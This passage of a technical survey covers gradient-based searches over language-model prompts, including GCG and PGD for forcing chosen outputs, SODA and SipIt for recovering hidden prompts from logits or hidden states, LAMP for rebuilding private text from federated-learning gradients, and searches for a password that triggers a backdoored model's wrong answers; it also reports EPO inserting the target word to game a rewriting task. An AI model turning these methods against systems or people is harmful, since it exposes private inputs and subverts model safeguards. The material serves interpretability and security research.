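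ARCA also bases that estimate on an average of 32 gradients, which it computes in one batch, each with a random token at the position. Jones and colleagues conjecture that this average describes the loss better across large distances than the gradient at the current token does, but this isn't true of every loss. In the toy example, the average gradient over A, B and C is (0.67, 0), which ranks B, the best token, last, so a shortlist of two would miss it.

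On actual models, averaging helped. In one set of tests, the task was to find a prompt that makes the model produce the name of a given US senator. The prompt could not share any tokens with the name. The table shows the success rate averaged over different prompt lengths and five random starts.

| Model | Allowed prompt tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Any | 72% | 58% |
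| GPT-2 Large | Lower case only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lower case only | 41% | 26% |

The output was fixed in these tests, so the exact term for output tokens did not affect the ranking. ARCA's lead therefore comes from averaging the gradients. ARCA computed 32 gradients per update and AutoPrompt computed one, but Jones and colleagues report that ARCA still finished much faster, presumably because a run stops as soon as it succeeds.

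GBDA, the method based on Gumbel-softmax, never exceeded 5% on the senators. On three-token internet comments that at least one method managed to produce from GPT-2 Large, it reached 4%, compared with 58% for ARCA and 29% for AutoPrompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GBDA, because Jones and colleagues took only the most probable token at each position, whereas Guo and colleagues had drawn up to 100 texts from the learned weights. But Jones and colleagues did give GBDA eight parallel starts, and the difference in sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

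When the search had to find the output as well as the prompt, AutoPrompt found no French or German prompts with English continuations, while ARCA found some. The searches also found prompts that revealed outdated knowledge in GPT-2. For example, it completed a prompt about Florida's governor with the name of Rick Scott, who had since become a senator.

### Where single swaps get stuck

GCG and ARCA both change one token at a time, so both can reach a local minimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though a better prompt exists. In the earlier example of making "Liberty" the next word, suppose the last two tokens are "house on" and the loss is 8. Suppose also that the loss is 8.4 for "Statue on", 8.1 for "house of" and 1 for "Statue of". Changing either token first raises the loss, and GCG will make such a swap only if every other candidate in the batch has an even higher loss.

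Testing pairs of swaps is difficult. Even with only shortlisted swaps, the 20-token example has 190 × 256², or about 12.5 million, possible pairs, almost 50,000 times the number of candidates in a step. The linear estimate is little help in choosing among them because it ignores how the two swaps interact.

Thompson and colleagues report that GCG and their extension of it often got stuck. The problem was worse when they also rewarded fluent text and an important word spanned two tokens, since changing either token alone leaves a fragment. They suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens, and Melamed and colleagues also call for editing several tokens at once.

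Because of local minima, GCG's result depends on luck. Cardoso and colleagues measured this by running GCG on 50 sparse autoencoder latents, three times from each of two starting prompts. These latents are features found by a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units. Runs from the same prompt differed only in their random choices, but the median gap between their highest and lowest final activations was 20% of the highest activation found in real text. The starting prompt had a modest effect. A prompt written by a language model beat one made of random tokens in 62% of configurations, although these had been the best and worst of six starting prompts in an earlier test.

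The starting text made a bigger difference for Melamed and colleagues. They took 100 requests, such as "Describe the star formation process.", and had the model Vicuna write 100 responses to each. GCG then looked for a different prompt p that made the same responses d₁, …, d₁₀₀ as probable as possible, using the loss

L(p) = −Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p).

They started some searches from arbitrary tokens and others from GPT-4's guess at the original request. Starting from the guess gave a closer match for 90% of the requests. GPT-4's guesses without any optimisation did about as well as GCG from arbitrary tokens. GCG was much more useful for improving the guess. For the request about stars, it reduced the divergence between the guess and the original prompt from 16.3 to 4.4. This divergence is 0 when each response is equally probable under both prompts.

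A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. This matters in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), where Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues count a famous quotation as memorised if a prompt with fewer tokens than the quotation makes the model produce it exactly. They start with five random tokens and run GCG for up to 200 steps. If it succeeds, they try again with one token fewer. If it fails, they add five tokens and allow more steps, because longer prompts usually take longer to optimise.

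By this test, Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations, but no random token sequences and no sentences from news articles published after its training. GCG gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, so the test can miss memorised text. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random search that uses no gradients. It was slightly worse at finding short prompts, but the differences between the kinds of text stayed the same.

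### Unreadable prompts

The basic loss does not favour readable text, and only a tiny share of token sequences are readable, so GCG usually produces gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues describe this gibberish as a mixture of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

The strange tokens in optimised prompts affect the model's response. When Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a marker for unknown text, responses generally changed more for optimised prompts than for ordinary ones. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that the most influential token in each prompt has an outsized effect. To make such tokens easier to interpret, the researchers built a vocabulary of whole words from a collection of simple stories. This removes word fragments but requires a model trained on that vocabulary.

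Melamed and colleagues tried to get readable prompts from an existing model. A fluency penalty reduced the number of strange tokens, but the prompts found without it matched the original request better in 70% of cases. They also removed the tokens that did not occur in a collection of English text, about 15,000 of the 32,000. The prompts then had fewer odd characters, with no statistically significant difference in how well they matched the original request.

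### Prompts that change when a model reads them as text

GCG optimises a sequence of tokens, but people normally give a model text. When the optimised tokens are converted to text, the tokeniser may split that text into different tokens, as with GBDA, and the loss may no longer be low.

If each token changed independently at the 2% rate that Guo and colleagues found, a 20-token prompt would stay intact only 67% of the time. GCG's prompts are probably more fragile, because GCG joins fragments that rarely occur together, while Guo and colleagues made small changes to ordinary text.

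The usual fix is to restrict the search to sequences that survive the round trip. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) writes the permitted set as

𝒜 = {a ∈ 𝒱ⁿ : tok(dec(a)) = a},

where dec turns tokens into text and tok splits the text into tokens again. The paper uses this rule in a search for text that makes a model return its original answers after researchers have edited facts stored in its weights. The search ranks swaps by gradient, as GCG does, and computes exact losses only for candidates in 𝒜. Checking a candidate takes only text processing, so the program can discard the unsuitable ones before running the model.

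The check should cover the whole input, because the last token of an optimised prompt can merge with the text that follows it. The restriction can also make local minima more common. Replacing one two-token word with another may require an intermediate prompt that fails the check, and a search that changes one token at a time then can't take that route, even if it leads to a much lower loss.

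## 2024 to 2026: relaxations held close to valid tokens, and tests with a known answer

GCG's exact tests make every step slow. Searching over mixtures of tokens is faster but may end far from any valid prompt. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) returned to mixtures and added a rule that pushes them towards single tokens. They adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for images, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest allowed point.

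### Projecting onto the simplex

PGD adjusts the token weights directly, without a softmax. A gradient step subtracts a multiple of each token's slope from its weight, so afterwards some weights may be negative and the total may no longer be 1. The projection finds the closest point on the simplex, separately for each position in the prompt:

1. Sort the updated values from largest to smallest, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₃ and so on.
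2. Find the largest ρ for which μ_ρ is greater than (μ₁ + … + μ_ρ − 1)/ρ. Call that fraction ψ.
3. Subtract ψ from every value, and replace any negative result with 0.

In the toy example, equal weights on A, B and C give slopes of 0, 2 and 0.67. A step size of 0.5 turns the weights into 0.33, −0.67 and 0. The two largest values pass the test in step 2 and the third fails, so ψ = (0.33 + 0 − 1)/2 = −0.33. Subtracting ψ from each value gives 0.67 for A, −0.33 for B and 0.33 for C, and B's weight becomes 0.

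The projection yields exact zeros because it shifts every value by the same amount and sets any negative results to 0. A softmax can make a weight tiny but never 0. With the projection, a token whose weight is 0 can also regain weight, which can't happen in exponentiated gradient descent. If the next step in the example uses a step size of 0.01, B's weight rises from 0 to 0.02.

### Limiting the spread

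Zeros alone don't guarantee a valid token, since the remaining weight may still be spread over several tokens. Geisler and colleagues measure the spread with the Gini index,

S(p) = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ².

It is 0 when one token has all the weight and 1 − 1/m when m tokens share the weight equally, so two equal tokens give 0.5 and ten give 0.9.

A second projection enforces a limit S* on this index. Let c be the point that divides the weight equally among the m tokens whose weight is still positive. The squared distance from c to p is Σⱼ pⱼ² − 1/m, so weights with a low Gini index are far from c. If p is closer to c than R = √(1 − S* − 1/m), the method moves p straight away from c until the distance is R. It then repeats the simplex projection if any weight has become negative. One pass may miss the limit slightly, but the search repeats the projection at every step. The published pseudocode reverses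 the comparison with R, which would spread the weights out, so this is presumably a misprint.

For one prompt on Falcon-7B-Instruct, the two projections together reduced the number of tokens with nonzero weight at each position from about 65,000 to about 10.

PGD forms a valid prompt by taking the token with the largest weight at each position. After every step, it runs the model on that prompt and records the exact loss. If many steps pass without improvement, it restarts from the best prompt so far. It returns the best prompt from the whole run.

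### A valid token, but the wrong one

A limit on spread favours tokens that already have a large weight. The best mixture in the toy example is 0.4 A, 0.2 B and 0.4 C. With a limit of 0.5, the second projection changes these weights to 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which removes B, the best token.

The same thing happens more gradually if we add a penalty of μ times the Gini index to the loss, then raise μ slowly and follow the minimum.

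| μ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Loss of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 17 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

B's weight falls to zero by μ = 2.4. The remaining weight then moves from A to C, because the best mixture of those two contains slightly more C. The penalty has forced a valid token, but C has a loss of 9, compared with 4 for B. Once μ exceeds about 7.5, B alone has a lower penalised loss than any other token or mixture, but by then the search is near a different local minimum and can't reach B in small steps. Testing the token with the largest weight at every step doesn't find B either, because B never has the largest weight on this path.

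### What PGD costs, and what it reaches

On Vicuna, a model with 7 billion weights, PGD completed 28.2 steps per second and GCG completed 0.3. The PGD figure is an average over 25 prompts run in parallel on one graphics processor. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time. This speedup is smaller than the 94-fold difference in steps per second because each GCG step compares up to 256 real prompts.

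The loss was the negative log-probability of a chosen target response. The full method reached an average loss of 0.078, equivalent to a probability of about 92% for the whole response. The average was 0.085 without the Gini projection, and 0.092 with neither the projection nor variable prompt length.

The standard errors are between 0.009 and 0.014, so these differences are too small to show that limiting the spread helped. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of PGD's improvement over GBDA, the Gumbel-softmax method, to the choice of relaxation. They also found that PGD sometimes ran for many steps before producing a better valid prompt, and concluded that good token prompts are much harder to find than good mixtures.

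The length of the input can be relaxed too. Each position has a number m between 0 and 1, and the model adds log m to the attention scores that other positions give it. This multiplies the position's attention weights by m before they are normalised to sum to 1. At m = 0 the token has no influence, so gradient descent can insert or remove a token gradually by changing m.

### Hiding a prompt and looking for it

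When a search fails, researchers usually can't tell whether a suitable prompt exists. They can remove this doubt by choosing a prompt first, recording what the model computes from it, and then trying to recover the prompt from that record. The loss measures the mismatch with the record and is 0 for the original prompt, so a search that ends with a loss above 0 has failed.

This also makes the relaxation less misleading. If the hidden token in the toy example is B and the record is B's embedding, the loss becomes (x − 3)² + 9(y − 1)². This loss is lowest at B, so perfect optimisation leaves no discretisation error.

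A loss of 0 proves that the search has recovered the original prompt only if no other prompt produces the same record. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts to a left-to-right model almost surely give different hidden states at their last token. Hidden states are the vectors that the model computes at each position.

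The squared distance between the states of any two prompts is a function of the model's weights. Standard transformer components make this function real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is 0 either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Randomly drawn weights therefore give the two prompts the same state with probability 0. The researchers also show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps cannot compress a region with volume into a set with none, so training preserves the result.

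The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the states are, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances for about 5 billion pairs of prompts. They found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.62, and their threshold for a collision was 10⁻⁶.

Generated text identifies a prompt much less reliably than logits do. *GPT, But Backwards* tested this with random prompts of up to three tokens. When the record was a single output token, 98.2% of the prompts that reproduced it were not the original. That share fell to 15.0% with 25 output tokens and to 0 with 50. When the record included the two highest logits for one output token, every prompt the search accepted was the original.

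### SODA, line by line

*GPT, But Backwards* introduces a search called Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA). It stores a table Z with one number per token at each position, and all the numbers start at 0. Each step goes as follows, with the settings for TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories:

1. Apply a softmax with temperature 0.05 to Z and feed the resulting mixture to the model.
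2. Compute the mismatch with the recorded output and its gradient with respect to Z.
3. Update two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square.
4. Move Z against the first average divided by the square root of the second, multiplied by 0.065.
5. Multiply all of Z by 0.9.
6. Take the largest entry at each position, run the model on those tokens, and stop if the mismatch is 0 up to numerical error.
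7. Every 50 steps, set both running averages to 0. Every 1,500 steps, also replace Z with small random numbers.

Steps 3 and 4 are Adam without its usual bias correction, which compensates for averages that start at 0 and are too small at first. The average of the squared gradient grows more slowly than the average of the gradient, so without the correction SODA takes larger steps than normal after every reset. If the gradient stayed constant, the steps would begin at 1.4 times the usual size and rise to about 3 times after a dozen steps.

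The decay in step 5 pulls the mixture back towards equal weights, the opposite of what PGD's Gini limit does. The low temperature still keeps the mixture near single tokens, because a difference of 0.5 between two entries of Z makes one weight about 22,000 times the other. The decay also leaves only 35% of a gradient update after ten steps, so the search can abandon an early choice.

These details account for nearly all of SODA's success. The full method recovered 79.5% of the hidden prompts in the main test, which used random sequences of 1 to 10 tokens. It recovered 20.0% without the decay, 44.2% without the resets, and 45.5% with the bias correction restored. With the softmax but none of the other three changes, it recovered 23.4%, about the same as the 24.6% for gradient descent on free embeddings. Optimising weights over the vocabulary therefore brought no benefit by itself, but it made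 the other changes possible.

### Recovery by prompt length

In these tests, the record of the model's output was the full set of logits for one token. The table gives the percentage of random prompts that SODA recovered exactly within 100,000 steps, out of 1,000 prompts of each length.

| Model | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
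| GPT-2 Small | 99.3 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 96.2 | 87.2 | 35.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Each added token multiplies the number of possible prompts by about 50,000 on the first three models. Going from eight tokens to ten on TinyStories-33M cut the success rate by only a factor of five, so the gradient is clearly guiding the search. Model size mattered little for GPT-2, although GPT-2 XL is almost 18 times as large as GPT-2 Small. The Qwen models were harder, possibly because their vocabulary is three times as large.

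A continuous search on a long prompt has far more numbers to adjust than to match. TinyStories-33M computes its next-token logits from a final hidden state of 768 numbers. One free embedding also has 768 numbers, but ten have 7,680. The search can therefore probably match the recorded logits closely with inputs that are not tokens, which would help explain why long prompts are difficult to recover. SODA recovered the first and last tokens of a prompt more often than those in the middle. The last token probably has the most influence on the recorded logits, but *GPT, But Backwards* does not explain why the first was also recovered more often.

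Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. SODA recovered 95.7% of prompts taken from children's stories and 87.6% of those from Reddit comments. With 100 random starts, it recovered some story prompts as long as 17 tokens.

### SODA against GCG

The study also ran other methods on the same hidden prompts with the same loss. One of them, PIA, optimises embeddings and then tests replacement tokens at each position.

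| Method | Whole prompt correct, from logits | Individual tokens correct, from logits | Whole prompt correct, from 25 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 83.8% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 17.7% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 29.1% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 15.9% | 1.6% |

The researchers gave GCG 700 steps with 700 candidates each, about 490,000 forward passes, so that its longest runs took about as long as SODA's. GCG placed 29.1% of the tokens correctly but recovered only 11.8% of the prompts in full, as we would expect if it often reached a partly correct prompt that no single swap improved. But they ran GCG from only one start, while SODA could restart up to 66 times in 100,000 steps. Some of SODA's lead may come from restarting, which GCG could also do.

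SODA's lead over GCG also depends on how much information the search has. When the search had only text, SODA recovered about twice as many prompts as GCG, but both methods failed on more than 96% of prompts.

Outside such a test, a failed search is again hard to interpret, because an auditor who has only an output doesn't know whether a suitable prompt exists or how long it is. *GPT, But Backwards* suggests using past success rates. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so if it finds nothing, the paper concludes with 90% confidence that any prompt behind the output has another length. This doesn't quite follow, because the answer also depends on how likely a four-token prompt was before the search. A failed search lowers a probability of 50% to 9%, but it lowers a probability of 90% only to 47%.

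### Reproducing the output instead of the prompt

Denamganaï and Subr object to counting only recovery of the original prompt as a success, since other prompts can produce the same text. Their method, published in February 2026, searches for any prompt that makes the model generate a given text.

Like GBDA, it optimises Gumbel-softmax mixtures, but it also learns a separate temperature for each position,

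τᵢ = ε + τ₀ (1 + tanh φᵢ),

where φᵢ is an adjustable number and ε is a small constant that keeps the temperature above zero. Adam updates φᵢ along with the logits, so each temperature can move between ε and ε + 2τ₀. The method is differentiable from end to end because mixtures can also replace the tokens that the model generates and reads back. In the main version, the model reads the target's own tokens instead, which makes the search faster.

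Denamganaï and Subr built 20-token test targets by repeatedly choosing roughly the k-th most probable next token, with k from 1 to 21. A higher k gives stranger text. They then measured how much of the target the model reproduced, in the right order, when it always picked its most probable token. With 80-token prompts and 2,048 steps, reproduction was perfect or nearly perfect, depending on the model. Prompts of 10 tokens did worse. A version with fixed temperatures did only slightly better than REINFORCE, an unbiased but very noisy gradient estimator, so the learned temperatures were the most important addition.

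Denamganaï and Subr found that a fixed temperature of 100 gave both less bias and less variance than a temperature of 1, although reducing one usually increases the other. This may be partly because a high temperature shrinks the whole gradient, including its errors.

SODA did much worse in these tests and stopped improving after about 200 steps. But 2,048 steps allow only one restart at the interval that *GPT, But Backwards* used, and SODA had only text to match, a setting in which it was also weak in the earlier study.

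In that study, the objection matters mainly when the output is short. For random prompts of up to three tokens and a single output token, SODA recovered the original in 0.7% of cases. Since 98.2% of the prompts that reproduced the output differed from the original, SODA must have found a working prompt in roughly 40% of cases, almost all of which an exact-match score counts as failures. With 25 output tokens, it recovered the original in 14.8% of cases and found any working prompt in only about 17%, so when it missed the original, it usually found no working prompt.

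### Recovery from training gradients

In federated learning, participants train a shared model without sending each other their data. Each participant computes the gradient of the training loss on its own text and sends that gradient, which contains one number for every weight in the model and so is much larger than a single output. In *LAMP*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the text by searching for an input that would produce the same gradient.

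LAMP begins with random embeddings and alternates between two kinds of optimisation:

1. Take 75 gradient steps on the embeddings to reduce the mismatch with the shared gradient. A penalty holds their average length close to that of real tokens, because otherwise they keep growing.
2. Try 200 rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens or moving a phrase, and keep one if it lowers the sum of the mismatch and a fluency penalty computed by GPT-2.

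It repeats this up to 30 times and then replaces each embedding with the nearest token by cosine similarity. The experiments assumed that the length of the text and its class label were known. The table compares versions of the method on sentences that were mostly five to nine words long, with BERT as the shared model. The scores measure how closely the recovered sentences matched the originals in single words and in pairs of adjacent words, where 100 is a perfect match. TAG is an earlier method that optimises only embeddings.

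| Method | Single words | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TAG | 78.9 | 10.2 |
| LAMP | 89.6 | 51.9 |
| LAMP without rearrangements | 86.6 | 29.6 |
| LAMP with rearrangements but no fluency penalty | 86.7 | 26.6 |
| LAMP with rearrangements only at the end | 87.4 | 28.6 |

Even TAG found most of the words but rarely put them in the right order. A shared gradient sums contributions from every position, so "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can match it about equally well. Rearranging tokens helped only when GPT-2 scored the result and further gradient steps started from the new order. Much of the recovered order therefore came from knowledge of English rather than from the gradient, and LAMP would probably do worse on random tokens. LAMP also did worse on longer texts, with scores falling to 64.7 for words and 16.3 for word pairs on film reviews of mostly 14 to 27 words.

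### A signal for every position

Input tokens are much easier to recover from the hidden states at every position than from a shared gradient. In a model that reads from left to right, the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens. The first state depends only on the first token, so a search can test tokens until one reproduces that state. Once the first token is known, the second state depends on only one unknown token, and the search can continue in the same way through the rest of the input.

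Nikolaou and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called SipIt. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, it needs at most T × V tests, although there are Vᵀ possible prompts. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about a million tests for 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. The search can confirm "Statue" before it considers "of", so "Statue of" no longer causes the trouble it did for searches that change one token at a time. There are also now as many recorded numbers as unknown ones, since each unknown embedding has a recorded state of the same size.

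SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to test first. It optimises a free embedding to match the recorded state, tests the nearest token after every step, and excludes that token if its state doesn't match. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every prompt from GPT-2 Small, averaging 28 seconds each. Testing tokens in random order also recovered them all but took 3,890 seconds on average. PEZ took over 6,000 seconds and recovered none.

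SipIt is guaranteed to find the right token even when the recorded states are noisy, as long as the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would give. In tests with 10-token prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, with weights compressed to 4 bits, it recovered every prompt after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position.

Nikolaou and colleagues had access to the hidden states at all positions. Their theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle to recover the prompt, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. SODA's results suggest that this case is much harder. SODA recovered 0.2% of random 10-token prompts on GPT-2 Small from the logits after the last token, which the model computes from the last state.

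*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used the same kind of record to test a search that projects only once per position. The search optimised an embedding for up to K steps without projection, then tested the C nearest tokens in order of distance. If none reproduced the state, it accepted the nearest token. On 10-token pieces of web text, it recovered 66.9% of prompts from GPT-2 Small with K = 1,000 and C = 2,000, and 97.5% with K = 2,000 and C = 10,000.

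They credit the longer list of candidates for the improvement, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with C fixed at 2,000, increasing K to 2,000 was enough to reach about 84%. A list of 10,000 tokens is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so for difficult tokens the method comes close to trying every token. SipIt recovered all of the same 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate of these two versions recovered 96% at 30.6.

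Most of the errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of these tokens lie in a crowded region, where a small error in the optimised vector is enough to make the wrong token the nearest. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits have more space around them, and these tokens were easier to recover.

A wrong token is easy to detect without knowing the original text. If all the accepted tokens are correct, running the model on them gives states whose total mismatch with the recorded states stays around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token, the total jumps and keeps rising, because every later state depends on that token. By the end of a prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude. A search could go back to the position where the total first jumped and test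 more candidates there. SipIt does not need to go back, because it moves to the next position only after finding a match.

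## 2024 to 2026: finding inputs that activate a chosen feature

Researchers score a search for text that activates a feature by how strongly the text activates it. Nobody knows the highest possible activation, so they can't check whether they have reached it, whereas researchers who search for a prompt they hid can check whether they have found it. They usually compare the result with the highest activation that existing text produces.

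The standard way to interpret a feature is dataset search, which lists the existing passages that activate the feature most. Optimising an input is worthwhile only if the result adds something to that list or is easier to obtain.

### What a dataset search can miss

The sentences that most activate a neuron can depend heavily on the dataset searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are unrelated.

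A dataset can also lack the text that activates a feature most. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. The neuron responds to phrases like "for example" and to the misspelling "exmaple", and a combination such as "i.e. for example" activates it more than either phrase alone. A dataset search would have to cover a great deal of text to find these inputs.

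Properties that occur together are also hard to separate, as with photographs. If nearly every passage about some subject is in French, the passages that activate a feature most strongly can't show whether it responds to the subject or to the language. Cardoso and colleagues point out that optimisation can separate the two.

Optimisation takes less compute than scanning a dataset only when there are few features to study. Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. One of their optimisation runs tests 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens, or about 0.9 million tokens, so the scan processes as much text as roughly 540 runs. But a scan can record thousands of features at once, while each run covers one. By this rough count, optimisation takes less compute for up to a few hundred features, or fewer if each feature needs several runs.

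### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson and colleagues named their extension of GCG Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). It looks for prompts that activate a feature strongly and are also readable. For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t), with H(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where f is the feature's activation and p is a language model's prediction. H is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model finds each token likely after the ones before it. The constant λ sets the strength of this fluency penalty.

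Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a typical probability of about 1 in 40 per token. The standard deviation is 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues count a prompt with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably similar to real text.

No single λ suits every feature. EPO therefore holds eight prompts, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. Each step goes as follows:

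1. Make 32 variants of each prompt by single swaps from GCG's gradient shortlists, using the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty.
2. Run the model on all the variants to get their activations and cross-entropies.
3. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the variant with the highest L.

If the same variant wins under several values of λ, it takes several of the eight places. Requiring eight different winners worked substantially worse. GCG is the special case of this method with one prompt and λ = 0.

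The table illustrates the selection with three prompts that EPO found using the logit difference for "dog" as the score.

| Prompt | Score f | Cross-entropy H | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | −44.1 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | −2.10 | −50.1 |
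| A mixture of "canine", other words and code symbols | 4.57 | 8.81 | 3.69 | −4.24 | −83.6 |

Each value of λ selects a different prompt. The user gets all of these prompts at the end and can choose how much activation to give up for readability.

EPO also restarts to escape local minima. Every 30 steps it draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt for that value and deletes the other seven. The results are much worse immediately afterwards, but Thompson and colleagues report that they are typically better at every level of fluency ten steps later.

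### The "example" neuron

Restarts do not make EPO's outcome reliable. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron that responds to "for example", each time from different random tokens. The best activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5.

This variation affects the interpretation of the neuron as well as the score. Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, such as "eg", "so if" or the Spanish "ejemplo", but many unrelated prompts reached activations up to 5. Someone who ran the search once and got an activation of 2.4 could easily have concluded that the neuron responds to something else.

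Several of the strongest prompts combine two such phrases, as in "ie example, if", which suggests that the model detects several phrases separately and adds up the results. At a cross-entropy of 4, the neuron's activation was 1 to 1.5 higher on the optimised prompts than on anything in the 500 million tokens of real text.

EPO was much less informative about a neuron in layer 3. Its prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the best dataset example, which scored 4.6. But they contained words for components such as "nodal" and "modules", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not identify a common meaning, even among the prompts with the highest activations.

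They also tested EPO on random directions in the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They chose 50 directions in each of seven layers and measured how closely a prompt could align the residual stream with each one. EPO beat a search through 100 million tokens of real text when its prompts could be arbitrarily strange, because it found text unlike anything in the dataset. When they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset search did slightly better.

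### From neurons to SAE latents

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a prompt that strongly activates one may show only part of what it does. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find features with a single meaning. An SAE computes its latents by multiplying a vector of the model's activations by a matrix, adding a constant vector and applying a function that leaves most entries at zero. To search for a latent's meaning, one can run EPO with that latent's activation as f, with no other changes. According to Cardoso and colleagues, a first attempt in 2024 produced moderately interpretable prompts.

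*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of tests for such searches and proposes two additions to EPO. Both change many tokens at once, which a search that swaps one token at a time cannot do.

Every 50 steps, EPO-Assist gives the current prompts to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. GPT-4o looks for what the best prompts have in common and writes new ones. EPO then continues from both GPT-4o's prompts and its own.

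EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a model that fills gaps using the text on both sides. Every 15 steps, the method keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, and keeps each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA then rewrites the rest, which is about 20 tokens in the 36-token prompts used in these experiments.

Graham and colleagues report results for 102 latents of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. They took each method's highest activation among prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range they observed in human writing. The table gives the percentage of latents on which each method beat plain EPO and the best dataset examples.

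| Method | Beat plain EPO | Beat dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 60% | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 57% | 95% |
| EPO | – | 95% |
| GCG | 6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 3% | 17% |

The two additions help only modestly. The 95% confidence intervals for their win rates against EPO are 51% to 70% for EPO-Inpainting and 47% to 66% for EPO-Assist. The advantage over GPT-4o alone is much clearer, even though GPT-4o was given the best dataset examples and a written description of each latent.

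GCG's win rate is low partly because the comparison counted only prompts within the permitted cross-entropy range, however strongly other prompts activated the latent. GCG produced prompts within that range for only 80 of the latents. The ranking also depends on how activation is scored. When Graham and colleagues used the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest, GCG beat EPO on 68% of latents and both extended versions on about 60%, even within the same cross-entropy range.

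A search can also reach a high score in an unintended way. In another test, the task was to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a chosen word became a more likely ending. In 8 of the 20 stories that the researchers inspected, EPO inserted the chosen word itself. In a story that was meant to end with experts calling a health plan "rash", it wrote about shingles and fever, which made the word likely in its medical sense.

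Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions incorrectly whenever a password appeared in the prompt, then searched for the password by optimising the prompt to make wrong answers more likely. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither found a password of two or three tokens, probably because part of a password changes the answers too little to guide the search.

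### Optimising the description instead of the input

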